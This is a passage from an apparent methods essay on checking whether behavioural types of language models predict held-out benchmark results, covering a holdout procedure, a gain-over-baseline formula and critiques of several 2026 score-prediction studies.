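The strongest test of a set of types is whether they predict results that nobody used to form them, for models that nobody used either:

1. Divide the items into two sets, preferably with different topics or formats.
2. Hold out some models, either whole families or every model released after a certain date.
3. Form the types from the remaining models' results on the first set of items.
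4. Assign each held-out model to a type using its results on the first set.
5. Predict its results on the second set from the averages of that type.
6. Compare the errors with those of simpler predictions.

The simpler predictions are essential. Any sensible method will predict that strong models pass easy items. A type is useful only if it improves on what a researcher could predict from the model's overall score and its family:

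gain from types = 1 − (error using score, family and type)/(error using score and family)

Suppose the average squared error is 0.20 when the prediction is each item's average, 0.12 with the overall score and family, and 0.11 once the type is added. Most of the improvement comes from the overall score and family, and adding the type reduces the remaining error by 8%. If a held-out model comes from a new developer, it has no family record, so the gain from the type is measured against the overall score alone.

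Step 1 uses different formats because a type might otherwise predict well only by capturing a habit tied to one format. For example, a model that nearly always answers "Yes" will do so on held-out items too, so a type based on that habit would predict well on more yes/no questions but fail on other formats.

The same test can compare types with scales. If the members of a type differ only by noise, the type's average should predict a new member's results at least as well as that member's own position on a scale. If models are spread out continuously, replacing a model's position with a group average loses information and makes predictions worse.

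### Prediction studies so far

Several studies run a similar test, though they predict from positions on scales instead of types. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method predicts a missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and a correction based on two dimensions.

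In the hardest test, the scores of each of 27 models were predicted using only models released before it, plus a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate the error, because known scores are counted as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. Some of the apparent improvement from one known score to ten comes from counting them this way.

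The study provides evidence that models differ in more than overall strength. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied the number of dimensions in a related method, two dimensions predicted hidden scores better than one, and using more than two made the predictions worse. Two also worked best for predicting the scores of models newer than those used for fitting. The second dimension has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and agentic search at the other. It may partly reflect when the models and tests appeared, since several older Claude models are at the coding end and two mathematics contests from 2026 are at the opposite end.

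They also show why a test needs a baseline for what people already know about a model. They gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict withheld scores. Its median error was 4.70 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden, about the same as their method's 4.63, and fell to 3.50 when the names were shown. A model's name identifies its developer and generation, though GPT-5.5 may also have remembered some published scores.

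*Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated detailed ability profiles for 41 models on one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict which items each model would pass on another. It measured success by AUC, the chance that an item the model passed had a higher predicted probability of being passed than an item it failed. AUC averaged 0.77 to 0.86 across pairs of benchmarks, compared with 0.50 for predictions based on a model's accuracy or a single ability score.

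That baseline is easy to beat because a single score gives every new item the same probability, so its AUC is 0.50 however good the score is. An item's pass rate among other models would be a much tougher comparison, since the same items are hard for most models. Without it, the result doesn't show whether the profiles capture differences between models or only help predict how hard an item is.

A test of types could borrow from the designs of other studies. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) holds out about a tenth of the models at a time, reveals between one and 15 of each model's scores and predicts the rest. Kearns includes a baseline that uses only model size, and also fits predictions to the lowest 80% of scores and tests them on the highest 20%. This split is closer to the real problem of predicting models that are better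 than any earlier ones.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* comes closest to checking whether tendencies predict behaviour. It estimated tendencies on one benchmark and used them to predict behaviour on held-out tasks. These predictions were better than those from capabilities alone. To separate tendencies from capabilities, the tendency benchmarks used easy questions that a model would get wrong because of a bias, not a lack of ability.

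However, the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards or away from each tendency, which made the differences larger and easier to measure than those between models as released. A test of behavioural types would have to work with these smaller differences and would need enough unrelated models to estimate them.
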